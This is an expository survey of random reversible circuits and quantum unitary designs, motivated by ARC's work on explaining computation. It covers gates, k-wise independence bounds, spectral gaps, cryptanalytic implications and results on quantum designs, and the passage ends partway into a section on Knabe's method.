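# Random Reversible Circuits and Pseudorandomness as Test Cases for Explaining Computation

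## Reversible circuits, random permutations and what it means to explain a circuit

A reversible circuit is a sequence of small logic gates, none of which loses information, so anyone who has the output can run the gates backwards to recover the input. The circuit shuffles the bit strings of a given length, and no two inputs produce the same output. In a random reversible circuit, the gates are chosen at random. Cryptographers study these circuits because they resemble block ciphers, the scrambling routines at the core of everyday encryption, and physicists study the quantum version as a model of how information spreads through matter and black holes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on explaining the behaviour of neural networks, uses them to study whether a computation that does something very unlikely must contain a reason for it in its internal structure. A random reversible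 circuit is about the simplest computation for which this question can be stated precisely.

### Gates and circuits

Aaronson, Grier and Schaeffer (2015), in *The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations*, define a reversible gate on k bits as a permutation of the k-bit strings, so no two strings share an output. The NOT gate flips one bit. The CNOT ("controlled NOT") gate flips its second bit if the first is 1, and the Toffoli gate flips its third bit if the first two are both 1. The ordinary AND gate is not reversible, since 00, 01 and 10 all give 0. A Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly because it leaves its first two bits unchanged. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two.

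A circuit on n bits has n wires, one per bit, and applies its gates one after another, each to a few wires. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates that any one wire passes through. For example, a circuit on three wires a, b and c might apply a Toffoli gate that flips c when a and b are both 1, then a CNOT gate that flips b when a is 1, then a NOT gate on a. Its size is three, and its depth is also three because wire a passes through every gate.

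| Input abc | After Toffoli | After CNOT | After NOT (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 100 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 | 101 |
| 010 | 010 | 010 | 110 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 | 111 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 010 |
| 101 | 101 | 111 | 011 |
| 110 | 111 | 101 | 001 |
| 111 | 110 | 100 | 000 |

The last column contains each of the eight strings once. Their order looks arbitrary until one reads the strings from right to left as binary numbers, with a as the ones digit. The circuit adds one to each of these numbers, except 7, which goes back to 0. The Toffoli gate carries into the fours digit, the CNOT gate carries into the twos digit, and the NOT gate changes the ones digit.

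### Why the gates have three bits

Two-bit gates are too weak to produce anything that looks random. All 4! = 24 of them are affine, meaning that each output bit is the XOR (the sum modulo 2) of some input bits, possibly flipped. A chain of affine maps of any length is also affine. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for using three-bit gates in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*. Of the 8! = 40,320 three-bit gates, only 1,344 are affine.

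On four or more wires, circuits of three-bit gates can compute only half of all permutations, the even ones. Any permutation is a series of swaps of two strings, and it is even or odd according to the number of swaps. On three wires the Toffoli gate makes a single swap, of 110 with 111, so it is odd. On four wires it makes two swaps, 1100 with 1110 and 1101 with 1111, so it is even. On n wires a three-bit gate repeats its action once for each setting of the other wires, or 2^(n−3) times. This number is even when n is at least four, so no sequence of such gates can compute an odd permutation. A classical theorem of Coppersmith and Grossman, which *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better* uses, shows that the gates generate all the even ones.

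Adding one on n wires is an odd permutation, because it moves through all 2^n strings in a single cycle, which takes 2^n − 1 swaps. So with four or more wires, no circuit of three-bit gates can add one without a spare wire. According to *Reversible Logic Synthesis with Minimal Usage of Ancilla Bits* (2015), one spare wire is enough for any permutation, and it can be a "borrowed" bit, whose unknown initial contents are restored at the end. The restriction to even permutations hardly matters for questions about randomness, because half of all permutations are even, and an observer who has seen the outputs for all but two inputs still cannot tell whether a permutation is even or odd.

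### A random permutation and a random circuit

There are (2^n)! permutations of the n-bit strings, so it takes about n·2^n bits to specify one. For n = 128, the block length of the AES cipher, that is roughly 4 × 10^40 bits. Specifying one gate of a circuit on 128 wires takes about 34 bits, enough to choose three wires (341,376 choices) and one of the 40,320 functions. A circuit of n² = 16,384 gates therefore takes only about 550,000 bits, or 70 kilobytes.

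Circuits of this kind have polynomial size, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds the number of gates, and they compute only a vanishing share of all permutations. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) notes that, by a simple counting argument, almost every even permutation needs on the order of 2^n gates, up to logarithmic factors. Aaronson and colleagues prove that 2^n times a polynomial in n is always enough, given a few spare wires. Different circuits also often compute the same permutation, which shrinks the share further. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues, 2023) shows that every permutation computable by circuits of a given size has exponentially many such circuits once there are gates to spare, if only because one can always insert a gate and then its inverse.

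The term "random circuit" is defined only once we specify an ensemble, which is a probability distribution over circuits. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* specifies one for circuits on 3n wires. Each circuit has n² layers, and each layer randomly divides the wires into n groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen uniformly from the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates. Other ensembles restrict gates to neighbouring wires, or apply one gate at a time to a random triple of wires.

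One layer of ARC's ensemble sends any single input to a uniformly random output, because each uniformly random gate sends its three bits to a uniformly random triple. But two inputs that differ in one bit are enough to distinguish the layer from a random permutation, since their outputs still agree on all but three wires. With more layers, the outputs for pairs, triples and longer lists of inputs become closer to those of a random permutation, at rates that mathematicians have worked out since Timothy Gowers first studied the problem in 1996.

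The quantum version replaces bits with qubits. The state of a qubit consists of two complex numbers, one for 0 and one for 1. Their squared magnitudes are the probabilities of reading each value, so they add up to 1. For n qubits there are 2^n such numbers, and a quantum gate multiplies the list by a unitary matrix, a linear map that preserves the sum of the squared magnitudes and always has an inverse. Every classical reversible gate is also unitary, since it only reorders the list. Two-qubit gates are enough here, because CNOT together with the one-qubit gates is universal. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) describes the standard random quantum circuit, in which each gate acts on two neighbouring qubits and is drawn independently from the Haar measure, the uniform distribution over unitaries. The Haar measure on all n qubits corresponds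 to the uniformly random permutation in the classical case.

### How to tell an ensemble from true randomness

The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes x. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 49% of the time are at distance 0.01. If a sample is equally likely to come from P or Q, the best possible guesser identifies its source with probability one half plus half the distance. For circuits, P is the distribution of a random circuit's outputs on a chosen list of inputs, and Q is the corresponding distribution for a uniformly random permutation.

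Total variation distance allows for a guesser with unlimited computing power. A distinguisher is an actual algorithm that plays the game, and its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "yes" on a permutation from the ensemble and how often it does so on a uniformly random one. Affine permutations, for example, are easy to distinguish from uniformly random ones. The distinguisher picks three different strings x, y and z at random, queries the permutation on these and on x ⊕ y ⊕ z (⊕ is bitwise XOR), and answers "yes" if the four outputs XOR to zero. This always happens for an affine permutation but has probability only about 2^−n for a uniformly random one, so four queries give an advantage close to 1.

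With unlimited computing power, one can distinguish any ensemble of polynomial-size circuits from truly random permutations. In the 128-wire example, 4,400 outputs contain more bits than the circuit's description, so one could check whether any of the roughly 2^550,000 circuits produces them. For a truly random permutation, almost certainly none would. No computer could finish this search, so cryptographers consider only distinguishers that run in polynomial time. The conjecture that deep random reversible circuits pass every polynomial-time test also goes back to Gowers and remains open.

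The algorithm's access to the circuit also matters. With query access, it can only choose inputs and see the outputs, while with circuit access it has the list of gates. Consider a circuit on 100 wires that flips the last bit only if the first 98 are all 1. It can be built from three-bit gates, and the number of gates needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits checked, by a result of Barenco and others that *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better* also uses. The circuit changes only four of the 2^100 possible inputs. Someone who tries random inputs will almost certainly never find one of them, but someone with the gate list can work out which four they are.

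With circuit access, though, comparing a circuit with a uniformly random permutation no longer makes sense, because the permutation has no short gate list. The comparison has to be between two ensembles of circuits, such as ordinary random circuits and circuits that someone has tampered with. The gate list doesn't always help, either. In obfuscation, cryptographers try to rewrite a program so that reading its text reveals nothing beyond what the program does.

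### Detecting, estimating and explaining

Detecting, estimating and explaining are different tasks that are easy to confuse. Detecting means deciding whether a circuit is unusual for its ensemble. Estimating means giving a number for some aspect of its behaviour, such as the fraction of inputs on which the first output bit equals the first input bit. (The fraction on which the first output bit is 1 would be a poor choice, since it is exactly one half for every reversible circuit.) Explaining means identifying the structure that produces that number.

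An example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how the three differ. An ordinary circuit has 100 input bits and one output bit. A rough calculation from the gates suggests that the output is 1 half the time, but the true figure is 0.49. Running about 10,000 random inputs is enough to detect the difference, since the average then has a standard error of 0.005, and the same runs supply the estimate. But they don't identify the cause. Perhaps different gates reuse the same inputs, so their outputs are correlated in a way the rough calculation ignored. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits affect the output, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible settings. In that case, there is nothing to explain beyond the fact that only ten bits matter. The remaining percentage point is due to chance, well within the normal variation of 1,024 coin tosses, and the way to find it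 is to run all 1,024 cases.

ARC also uses "explanation" in a narrower, and in one respect looser, sense than the everyday one. An explanation is a string of advice in some formal language, which an algorithm reads along with the circuit and uses to check or estimate the circuit's behaviour. The string may be as long as the description of the computation itself, and people need not be able to understand it. This definition makes it possible to test whether a circuit has been explained, but it may disappoint a reader who hoped to understand the circuit.

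Suppose a random reversible circuit with 128 wires and 16,384 gates returns every input unchanged. If it behaved like a uniformly random permutation, the chance of this would be 1 in (2^128)!, by the heuristic that *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* applies to this case. But a circuit also returns every input unchanged if it consists of pairs in which a gate is immediately followed by its inverse. Chamon and colleagues use such pairs to derive a lower bound on the number of circuits that do nothing, and for a circuit of this size their bound gives a probability of at least 2^−276,000. That is tiny, but it is larger than the first probability by a factor with more than 10^40 digits. So if such a circuit turns up, the sensible guess is that its gates cancel in some systematic way, and a list of the cancelling pairs, where one exists, completely explains the behaviour.

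### What a test case needs

Cancelling pairs are too easy an example to learn much from. In the same overview, ARC says it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying structure. It says that good toy examples on simple models of computation would be "a huge win" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

A useful example needs a known answer so that we can check whether a method got it right. The obvious way to get one is to build a circuit with a chosen property and mix it in with random ones. But if the construction leaves an irrelevant trace, such as an unusual number of NOT gates, a method can use that trace to pick out the planted circuits without detecting the property.

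It also needs a reference distribution that defines "usual", and ARC's first attempt went wrong on this point. It used ordinary circuits with a single output bit and treated always outputting 1 as the astonishing property. Yet under some of the most natural distributions, most deep random circuits of that type compute a constant, so the property is not surprising. An algorithm could also check it well enough by running the circuit on a few inputs, without any explanation. Reversible circuits cannot become constant in this way, because their gates never map two different strings to the same string. The uniformly random permutation also gives them a reference that makes the arithmetic easy, although its use for circuits of polynomial size depends on the unproved conjecture.

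Last, the difficulty should be adjustable, so that one can find the point where a method stops working. For the circuit that flips its last bit when the first w bits are all 1, increasing w makes the flip harder to find. One random input in 32 triggers it at w = 5, but no realistic number of queries will reveal it at w = 98, even though the gate list is only about twenty times as long.

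## How fast random reversible circuits come to look random on a few inputs

Polynomial-size circuits can behave like a random permutation on a few inputs at a time, but their descriptions are too short for them to do so on all 2^n inputs. An ensemble of permutations is exactly k-wise independent if, for every choice of k distinct inputs, the list of their outputs is equally likely to be any list of k distinct strings. There are M = 2^n(2^n − 1)⋯(2^n − k + 1) such lists, slightly fewer than 2^(nk).

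Random invertible affine maps have this property for k = 3. If x, y and z are distinct, x ⊕ y and x ⊕ z are different nonzero strings, so equally many affine maps send the three inputs to any three distinct outputs. The property fails at k = 4, so four queries are enough to tell affine maps from random permutations. *Almost k-Wise vs. k-Wise Independent Permutations, and Uniformity for General Group Actions* (Alon and Lovett, 2013) reports efficient exact constructions for k = 2 and k = 3 but none for larger k, so most work is on an approximate version.

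An ensemble is ε-approximately k-wise independent if, for every k distinct inputs, the distribution of the list of outputs is within total variation distance ε of the uniform distribution over the M lists. A test that fixes its k queries in advance then has an advantage of at most ε, however much computing power it uses. For that purpose, ε = 2^−40, about one in a trillion, is very small. But He and O'Donnell point out that the definition is not especially strong unless ε is far below 2^(−nk). Each list should have a probability of about 2^(−nk), so an ensemble with ε = 2^−40 might never produce one list in every trillion. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (Chen, Haah and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a stricter "multiplicative" error, which requires the probability of every list to be correct to within a factor of 1 ± ε. An ordinary error of ε·2^(−nk) guarantees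 this.

### A random walk on tables of bits

We can write the k inputs as the rows of a table with n columns. A gate acts on the same columns in every row, and because it is reversible, distinct rows stay distinct. Most papers use gates that XOR one bit, the target, with a function of two other bits, the controls. There are 16 such functions, and the resulting gates include NOT, CNOT and Toffoli. For example, if two rows are 0110 and 0111, and a gate flips the first bit when the third and fourth are both 1, the first row stays the same and the second becomes 1111. The rows differed in one place before the gate and differ in two after it.

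Applying random gates one after another gives a random walk on the M possible tables. Each gate permutes the tables, so a table that starts uniformly random stays uniformly random. The ensemble of circuits with T gates is ε-approximately k-wise independent exactly when, for every starting table, the walk's distribution after T steps is within ε of uniform.

The speed of the walk depends on its M × M matrix P of transition probabilities. The largest eigenvalue of P is 1 and belongs to the uniform distribution. If the next largest is β, the spectral gap is γ = 1 − β. (P has no negative eigenvalues. For a fixed target and controls, the 16 gates form a group, so averaging over them is a projection, and P is an average of projections.)

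The number of gates follows from the gap in a few lines. At the start, all the probability is on one table. Subtract the uniform distribution from this, and what remains is a vector of Euclidean length less than 1. Each step shrinks it by a factor of at least 1 − γ, so after T steps its length is at most (1 − γ)^T, which is at most e^(−γT). The absolute values of its M entries add up to at most √M times the length, and total variation distance is half that sum. The distance is therefore at most ½√M·e^(−γT), which is no more than ε once

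T ≥ (1/γ) · (½ ln M + ln(1/(2ε))).

Since ln M is about 0.69nk, the number of gates is of the order of (nk + log(1/ε))/γ.

For k = 1, the gap γ is 1/n because each gate replaces one randomly chosen bit of the string with a fresh random bit. A bias in a single bit lasts until a gate targets that bit, which happens with probability 1/n at each step, and no other pattern lasts longer. Alex Brodsky and Shlomo Hoory observe in *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better* that the gap cannot grow as k increases, since any slowly fading pattern in k rows is also present in k + 1 rows. So the gap is at most 1/n for every k, and the research described below is about how much smaller it can be.

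### Two inputs on 64 wires

Suppose n = 64, k = 2, and the two strings differ in a single bit. If they agree on both of a gate's control bits, the gate flips both target bits or neither, so it doesn't change whether the strings agree at the target. If they differ on at least one control bit, the two target bits become independent random bits. The difference can therefore spread only when the differing bit is one of the two controls, which has probability 2/64, and the target bits then differ half the time. This gives a 1/64 chance per gate, so a second difference appears after 64 gates on average. Growth then speeds up because each differing bit can produce more, and after a few hundred gates the strings typically differ in about half their positions.

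At that stage, the two strings agree on both control bits about a quarter of the time. The probability that a gate refreshes whether the strings agree at a given position is therefore (1/64) × (3/4), or about 1/85. This is the slowest process left, and the gap is very close to this probability. With M ≈ 2^128, the term ½ ln M is 44.4, and with ε = 2^−40, the term that depends on ε is 27.0. The formula then gives about 85 × 71.4, or 6,100 gates. For ε = 2^−128, it gives about 11,300.

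The formula can't be very far off, though it is not exact. After T gates, the two strings still differ in only their original bit with probability at least (63/64)^T, whereas a random permutation would leave them that way with probability about 2^−64. It takes about 1,760 gates for (63/64)^T to fall to 2^−40, so the true number for ε = 2^−40 is between 1,760 and 6,100. More than half of the upper figure comes from ½ ln M, which allows for the worst case when starting from a single table.

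### From n^8 gates to n^3

For larger k, nobody has such a direct calculation, so one has to prove that the walk has no bottlenecks. Gowers (1996), in *An Almost m-wise Independent Random Permutation of the Cube*, gave the first proof, and with it the first polynomial bound on the number of gates needed. The canonical paths method picks a route of gates between every pair of tables and shows that no single step lies on too many routes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it bounds 1/γ by n²(n² + k)(n³ + k) and the number of gates by n³k(n² + k)(n³ + k), as Dujmovic and colleagues restate it. For fixed k, the bound on gates grows as n^8. At n = 64 that is about 3 × 10^14 before constants, while the real number for two inputs is a few thousand.

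*Simple permutations mix well* (Hoory, Magen and colleagues, 2005) used the same method to reduce the number of gates to n³k³, again up to logarithmic factors. Brodsky and Hoory then proved that 1/γ is at most a constant times n²k for every k up to 2^n − 2.

The proof compares the walk with a simpler one whose gap is known to be at least a constant times 1/k when k is at most a third of 2^n. Each step of the simpler walk picks one row of the table at random and replaces it with a random string different from the other rows. The proof then imitates each of these steps with gates. A row can be changed from x to y without disturbing the others by a permutation that sends x to y, y to z and z to x, where z is a string not in the table, and fixes every other string. This three-way swap takes a number of gates proportional to n.

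If all these imitations used the same few gates, those gates would be a bottleneck and the comparison would prove nothing. Brodsky and Hoory avoid this by relabelling the wires at random and passing through random helper strings, so that the current string and the next gate are nearly uniform at every stage. The comparison then loses one factor of n because each imitation has about n gates, and another because a given gate could appear at any of about n places in the sequence. Dividing 1/k by n² gives the bound. When k is too large for this argument, they compare the walk with one that applies random three-way swaps to the whole set of strings.

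### Gates between neighbours

These results are for circuits whose gates can act on any three wires, which are awkward to build in hardware. He and O'Donnell studied circuits with the wires in a line, where each gate acts on three consecutive wires. In their "brickwork" circuits, each layer fills the line with such gates, and the first gate's position varies from layer to layer. They proved that one random gate on neighbouring wires has a gap of at least 1/(n·Õ(k)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, and that a whole layer has a gap of at least 1/Õ(k). A brickwork circuit of depth n·Õ(k²) is therefore 2^(−nk)-approximately k-wise independent, up to a constant in the exponent.

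They took their method from physics, where researchers had used it to bound gaps for random quantum circuits. It derives the result for n wires from results for fewer wires. This induction works only when n is larger than about log k, so they use the Brodsky–Hoory bound for the smallest cases.

When the wires are arranged in a line, the depth must grow at least in proportion to n. A three-bit gate carries information across at most two wires, so the first wire can't affect the last until about n/2 layers have passed, and even 2-wise independence is impossible before then. Gay, He and Kocurek (2024), in *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits*, avoided this limit by arranging the wires in a √n × √n grid. They scramble each row with its own random one-dimensional circuit, then do the same to each column, and keep alternating. This needs depth of only √n·Õ(k³) for an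 error of 2^(−√n·k). The block cipher AES has a similar two-dimensional layout.

Each of the k inputs can be arranged as a grid of bits. If no two grids match in any row, scrambling the rows independently has nearly the same effect as scrambling everything at once. Most inputs meet this condition. For two random inputs on 1,024 wires, arranged 32 by 32, the chance that some row matches is at most about one in 17 million. The difficult inputs are pairs that differ in a single row, because their other rows stay identical to each other when the rows are scrambled. The column step spreads the difference to those other rows.

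A gap bound alone could not have given this depth, because the term ½ ln M in the formula would require a number of layers proportional to nk even if each layer had a constant gap. Gay, He and Kocurek need far fewer layers because the first round of row scrambling has already spread the probability over many tables. They have to overcome a factor of about 2^(√n·k), up to logarithms in the exponent, instead of about 2^(nk). In 2025, Gay and colleagues combined the line and grid results and extended them to lattices of higher dimension D, where the depth grows as n^(1/D) for fixed k and D.

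### Removing the dependence on k

All the gap bounds so far shrink as k grows. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap for gates on random triples of wires is at least a constant times 1/n³ for every k. Their gates are uniformly random three-bit gates instead of the XOR type.

Chen and colleagues start from a theorem of Martin Kassabov on expanders. Kassabov found sets of even permutations, of bounded size, whose random walk has a spectral gap above a fixed constant however many objects they permute. Chen and colleagues showed how to build each of these permutations from about n gates, each a NOT, CNOT or Toffoli gate. A walk that applies such gates one at a time in random order still has a gap of order 1/n³. Replacing each specific gate with a uniformly random gate on the same three wires can only speed up the mixing, so the bound also holds for ordinary random circuits.

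A second step raises the gap close to its upper limit of 1/n. It uses a lemma that two random permutations on overlapping sets of wires, applied in turn, come close to a random permutation on all the wires. The bound for n wires can therefore be built from bounds for blocks of only about log(nk) wires, where the cubic loss is small. The resulting gap is at least a constant times 1/(n·log³(nk)) for k up to about 2^(n/6.1), and circuits of Õ(n²k) gates achieve even the stricter multiplicative error.

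Gretta, He and Pelecanos (2024), in *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities*, attacked the term ½ ln M instead. They measured distance from uniform by entropy. For a function f on the tables, the log-Sobolev constant α is the smallest possible ratio between how much √f varies across single steps of the walk and the entropy of f. The number of steps needed is then at most a constant times

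(1/α) · (ln ln M + ln(1/ε)).

For n = 64 and k = 2, ln ln M is 4.5 and ½ ln M is 44.4. However, α is usually harder to bound than γ.

They first show that α is at least of order 1/(nk) for a variant of the walk that replaces one row at a time. Comparing this variant directly with the circuit walk, as in Brodsky and Hoory's proof, would again lose a factor of n², so they borrow another idea from the same paper. After a short initial run, the table is almost certainly "generic", meaning that its rows differ from each other within each of many small blocks of wires. In a generic table, the bits in one block are enough to identify a row, so changing one row takes only a short sequence of gates, and the comparison loses only logarithmic factors. The final bound is Õ(nk·log(1/ε)) gates.

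This theorem covers k up to 2^(n/50), which is k ≤ 5 at the AES block length of 128 bits. The hidden constants and logarithms may also be large, so, like most of these theorems, it describes how the number of gates grows, but an engineer can't use it to choose how many to use.

The table lists the bounds without constants or logarithmic factors in n and k. The sizes for the two earliest bounds come from applying the formula above to their gaps.

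| Result | Layout | Range of k | Size or depth for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers | any three wires | up to 2^(n/2) | n²(n² + k)(n³ + k)·(nk + log(1/ε)) gates |
| Hoory and colleagues | any three wires | up to about 2^(n/4) | n²k²·(nk + log(1/ε)) gates |
| Brodsky and Hoory | any three wires | up to 2^n − 2 | n²k·(nk + log(1/ε)) gates |
| He and O'Donnell | line, neighbours only | up to 2^n − 2 | depth k·(nk + log(1/ε)) |
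| Gretta and colleagues | any three wires | up to 2^(n/50) | nk·log(1/ε) gates |
| Chen and colleagues | any three wires | up to about 2^(n/6.1) | n·(nk + log(1/ε)) gates, multiplicative error |
| Gay and colleagues | square grid | up to 2^(O(√n)) | depth √n·k³, for ε = 2^(−√n·k) |

The newest advance on permutations concerns designed circuits, whose basic steps are Kassabov's permutations instead of random gates. Chen and colleagues had already shown that such circuits reach k-wise independence in depth proportional to nk + log(1/ε), with no extra logarithmic factors. Liu and Helsen (2026) showed in *(Almost) quadruply optimal unitary designs in 1D* how to carry out each of Kassabov's permutations in constant depth on an ordinary line of wires, by folding the line so that distant wires lie side by side. Earlier constructions needed a closed ring or connections between arbitrary wires.

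For random brickwork circuits on a line, the proven results are weaker in the classical case than in the quantum case. *Random unitary circuits with constant spectral gap* (Baer and Haah, 2026) proves that the quantum version has a gap that depends on neither n nor the number of uses, but its theorems do not cover permutations. Chen and colleagues expected their methods to give a gap of about 1/n for the classical version but did not carry out the proof. He and O'Donnell note that such a gap would improve on their own bound of 1/Õ(k) only when k is larger than n.

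### How few gates could be enough

A counting argument limits any further improvement. There are 16n(n − 1)(n − 2) ways to choose an XOR gate and its wires, or about 4 million for n = 64, so there are fewer than (16n³)^s circuits with s gates. For any k inputs, the circuits in the ensemble must together produce at least a fraction 1 − ε of the M possible lists of outputs, so s must be at least about nk/(3 log₂ n + 4). For 64 wires, this bound is about 2,900 gates for 1,000 inputs but only six for two inputs, which is far fewer than are needed.

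The counting argument is weak for small k because it applies to every family of permutations, including the best designed. *Derandomized Constructions of k-Wise (Almost) Independent Permutations* (Kaplan, Naor and Reingold, 2009) constructs families in which a permutation takes only about nk + log(1/ε) bits to describe, the best possible up to a constant factor. However, a short description does not guarantee that the permutation has a small circuit.

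Circuits with randomly placed gates are further limited because the gates may all miss a wire. With s gates, the probability that none targets the first wire is (1 − 1/n)^s, and then the first output bit equals the first input bit. The error is therefore at least half this probability, so for error at most ε, s must be at least about n·ln(1/(2ε)).

These two limits show that the best theorems are nearly optimal at both ends of the range of ε. For a fixed error such as 1%, the bound of Gretta and colleagues matches the counting limit up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 2^(−nk), the limit from missed wires is about n²k gates, which matches the bound of Chen and colleagues. At ε = 2^(−n), between these extremes, both theorems give about n²k gates, but the lower limit is only the larger of nk and n². These bounds agree if the number of inputs k is constant, but if k grows with n they can differ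 by a factor as large as n.

The dependence on n is optimal for the line and the grid because of the limit on how far information can travel, but the dependence on k probably isn't. Each layer contains about n/3 gates with four random bits each, so a counting argument gives a lower bound of order k on the depth, while the depth bounds in the theorems grow as k² on the line and k³ on the grid.

The counting argument, used in reverse, also shows that random circuits are hard to compress. If most long random circuits had short equivalents, they would compute too few distinct permutations to cover the required range of outputs. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that a random circuit of L gates, for L up to order 2^n, almost certainly has no equivalent with fewer than about L/(n³ log n) gates. For fixed n, complexity therefore keeps growing in proportion to L until L is exponentially large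 in n. However, the bound is too weak to be useful for circuits of moderate size. With 128 wires and 16,384 gates, L/(n³ log n) is well below 1.

### Which attacks this rules out

Cryptographers care about small values of k because several standard attacks on block ciphers use only a few inputs at a time. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of inputs with a fixed XOR difference and looks for an output difference that turns up too often. If an ensemble is ε-approximately 2-wise independent, each nonzero output difference has a probability within ε of 1/(2^n − 1), its probability under a random permutation. In linear cryptanalysis, the attacker looks for a set of input bits whose XOR tends to agree, or disagree, with the XOR of some set of output bits. The average square of this bias depends only on pairs of inputs, so 2-wise independence limits this attack too.

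Higher-order differential attacks XOR the outputs of 2^d related inputs. The four-query test for affine maps is the simplest example, with d = 2. If every output bit is a polynomial of degree less than d in the input bits, the XOR over a suitable set of 2^d inputs is always zero. Approximate k-wise independence with k = 2^d and a small ε rules this out, but the required k doubles each time d increases by one.

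An attacker may also choose each query after seeing the previous answers. According to Gay and colleagues, a theorem of Maurer and Pietrzak covers this case if we double the circuit, by drawing two circuits independently and running the first followed by the inverse of the second. The inverse is easy to build with XOR gates because each gate undoes itself, so we only have to reverse their order.

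All of these guarantees are averages over the ensemble, and they assume query access. A particular circuit can have an output difference that is much too common, and someone with the gate list may be able to find it. The guarantees also don't cover an attacker who makes more than k queries. A polynomial-time attacker can make any polynomial number of queries, so to cover all such attackers, k would have to grow faster than every polynomial in n. By the counting argument, the circuit's size would too.

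In early 2025, Gay and colleagues knew of no ensemble built from many local gates that was approximately 4-wise independent but easy to distinguish from random. Dujmovic and colleagues describe one, published later that year, in which each output bit of a round depends on only a constant number of input bits. It works for k-wise independence for any fixed k. However, it uses specially chosen rounds, and Gowers's conjecture about ordinary random gates is still open.

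## Unitary designs: the same question for quantum circuits

A classical circuit on n wires has only 2^n possible inputs, so we can run it on k of them and list the outputs. A quantum circuit also accepts superpositions of these inputs, and an experimenter can entangle its qubits with others held in a separate memory, so no finite table covers all the possibilities. The comparison with true randomness therefore has to include every experiment that uses the circuit t times.

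A truly random unitary is one drawn from the Haar measure, the only probability distribution over unitary matrices that stays the same when every matrix is multiplied by the same fixed unitary. If a Haar-random unitary acts on a single qubit that starts as 0, the probability of reading 1 is itself uniformly random between 0 and 1. A unitary on n qubits has 4^n − 1 parameters, not counting an undetectable overall phase, which comes to about a million for ten qubits. Because the number of parameters grows exponentially with n, almost every unitary needs exponentially many gates.

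If an experiment uses a unitary U t times, the probability of any result is a polynomial of degree t in the entries of U and of degree t in their complex conjugates. Its average over an ensemble depends only on the t-th moment operator

Mₜ = E[U^⊗t ⊗ Ū^⊗t],

where E is the average over the ensemble, ⊗t means t copies side by side, and Ū is the complex conjugate of U. An ensemble is an exact unitary t-design if its moment operator equals that of the Haar measure. For classical circuits, the corresponding average over one random gate is the transition matrix of the walk on tables.

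The four Pauli matrices, chosen with equal probability, are an exact 1-design on one qubit. I does nothing, X swaps 0 and 1, Z changes the sign of the number attached to 1, and Y combines X and Z. They are not a 2-design, which can be seen by applying the same random unitary to each of two qubits that start as 0 and then reading both. Under a random Pauli matrix the readings always agree, because I and Z leave both qubits at 0 while X and Y turn both to 1. Under a Haar-random unitary they agree with probability only 2/3. This is the average of p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that each qubit reads 0 and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A random Clifford unitary is an exact 3-design on any number of qubits. A unitary U is Clifford if, for every string P of Pauli matrices, UPU† is also such a string up to sign, where U† is the inverse of U.

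### What an approximate design promises

Let Φ(A) be the average output state when t copies of U act on an input state A, and let Φ_H(A) be the same average when U is Haar-random. A design has additive error ε if Φ(A) and Φ_H(A) differ by at most ε in trace norm for every A, including inputs entangled with a memory. The trace norm of a difference is the quantum counterpart of twice the total variation distance. If ε is small, an experimenter who uses all t copies at once can barely distinguish the design from the Haar measure, but the guarantee is weak against an experimenter who looks at the first result before preparing the second input.

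As with permutations, multiplicative error ε is a stronger requirement:

(1 − ε)Φ_H ≤ Φ ≤ (1 + ε)Φ_H.

Here Φ ≤ Φ′ means that Φ′ − Φ is completely positive, so it never yields a negative probability, even on entangled inputs. As Parella-Dilmé, Barberà-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong unitary designs in optimal depth and space*, the probability of every result is then within a factor of 1 ± ε of its Haar value, however small that value is. This also holds when each step of the experiment depends on earlier results.

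Cui, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Unitary designs in nearly optimal depth*, consider this stricter than most experiments need, because it controls probabilities too small to observe. They define a "measurable error", which limits the absolute difference that any adaptive experiment can detect when it uses the circuit t times. In their usual form, none of these guarantees covers an experimenter who can also run the circuit backwards.

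### The search for a constant gap

Each random gate is again one step of a random walk, now over unitaries. Its spectral gap Δ is 1 minus the norm of the difference between its moment operator and the Haar one. To reach multiplicative error ε, it is enough to take

(1/Δ) · (nt ln 4 + ln(1/ε))

steps. In 2016 Brandão, Harrow and Horodecki proved that the gap for one random gate is at least of order 1/(n·t^9.5), for t up to about 2^(2n/5). For t = 10, the factor t^9.5 is about three billion. Haferkamp later reduced the power to slightly more than 4.

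Chen and colleagues then removed almost all of the dependence on t by reducing the quantum problem to the classical one. Random permutations of the bit strings, random signs and random Clifford unitaries, applied in a suitable order, closely approximate a Haar-random unitary. The gap for random permutations therefore carries over to quantum circuits, and for gates on random pairs of qubits it is 1/(n·log⁴ t), up to a constant. The result still held only for t up to about 2^(2n/5).

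Baer and Haah removed both the logarithm and the limit on t. They studied brickwork circuits on a line, in which each step applies two layers of Haar-random two-qubit gates, with the second layer shifted by one qubit. The gap is greater than 2^−53 for every n and every t, so a depth of order nt + log(1/ε) is enough for a t-design with multiplicative error ε. No earlier bound for a walk with efficient steps was independent of both n and t.

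### From three qubits to a whole line

The proof uses a method that Knabe introduced in 1988 for chains of quantum spins. The method derives a gap for a system of any size from a calculation on a small part of it.

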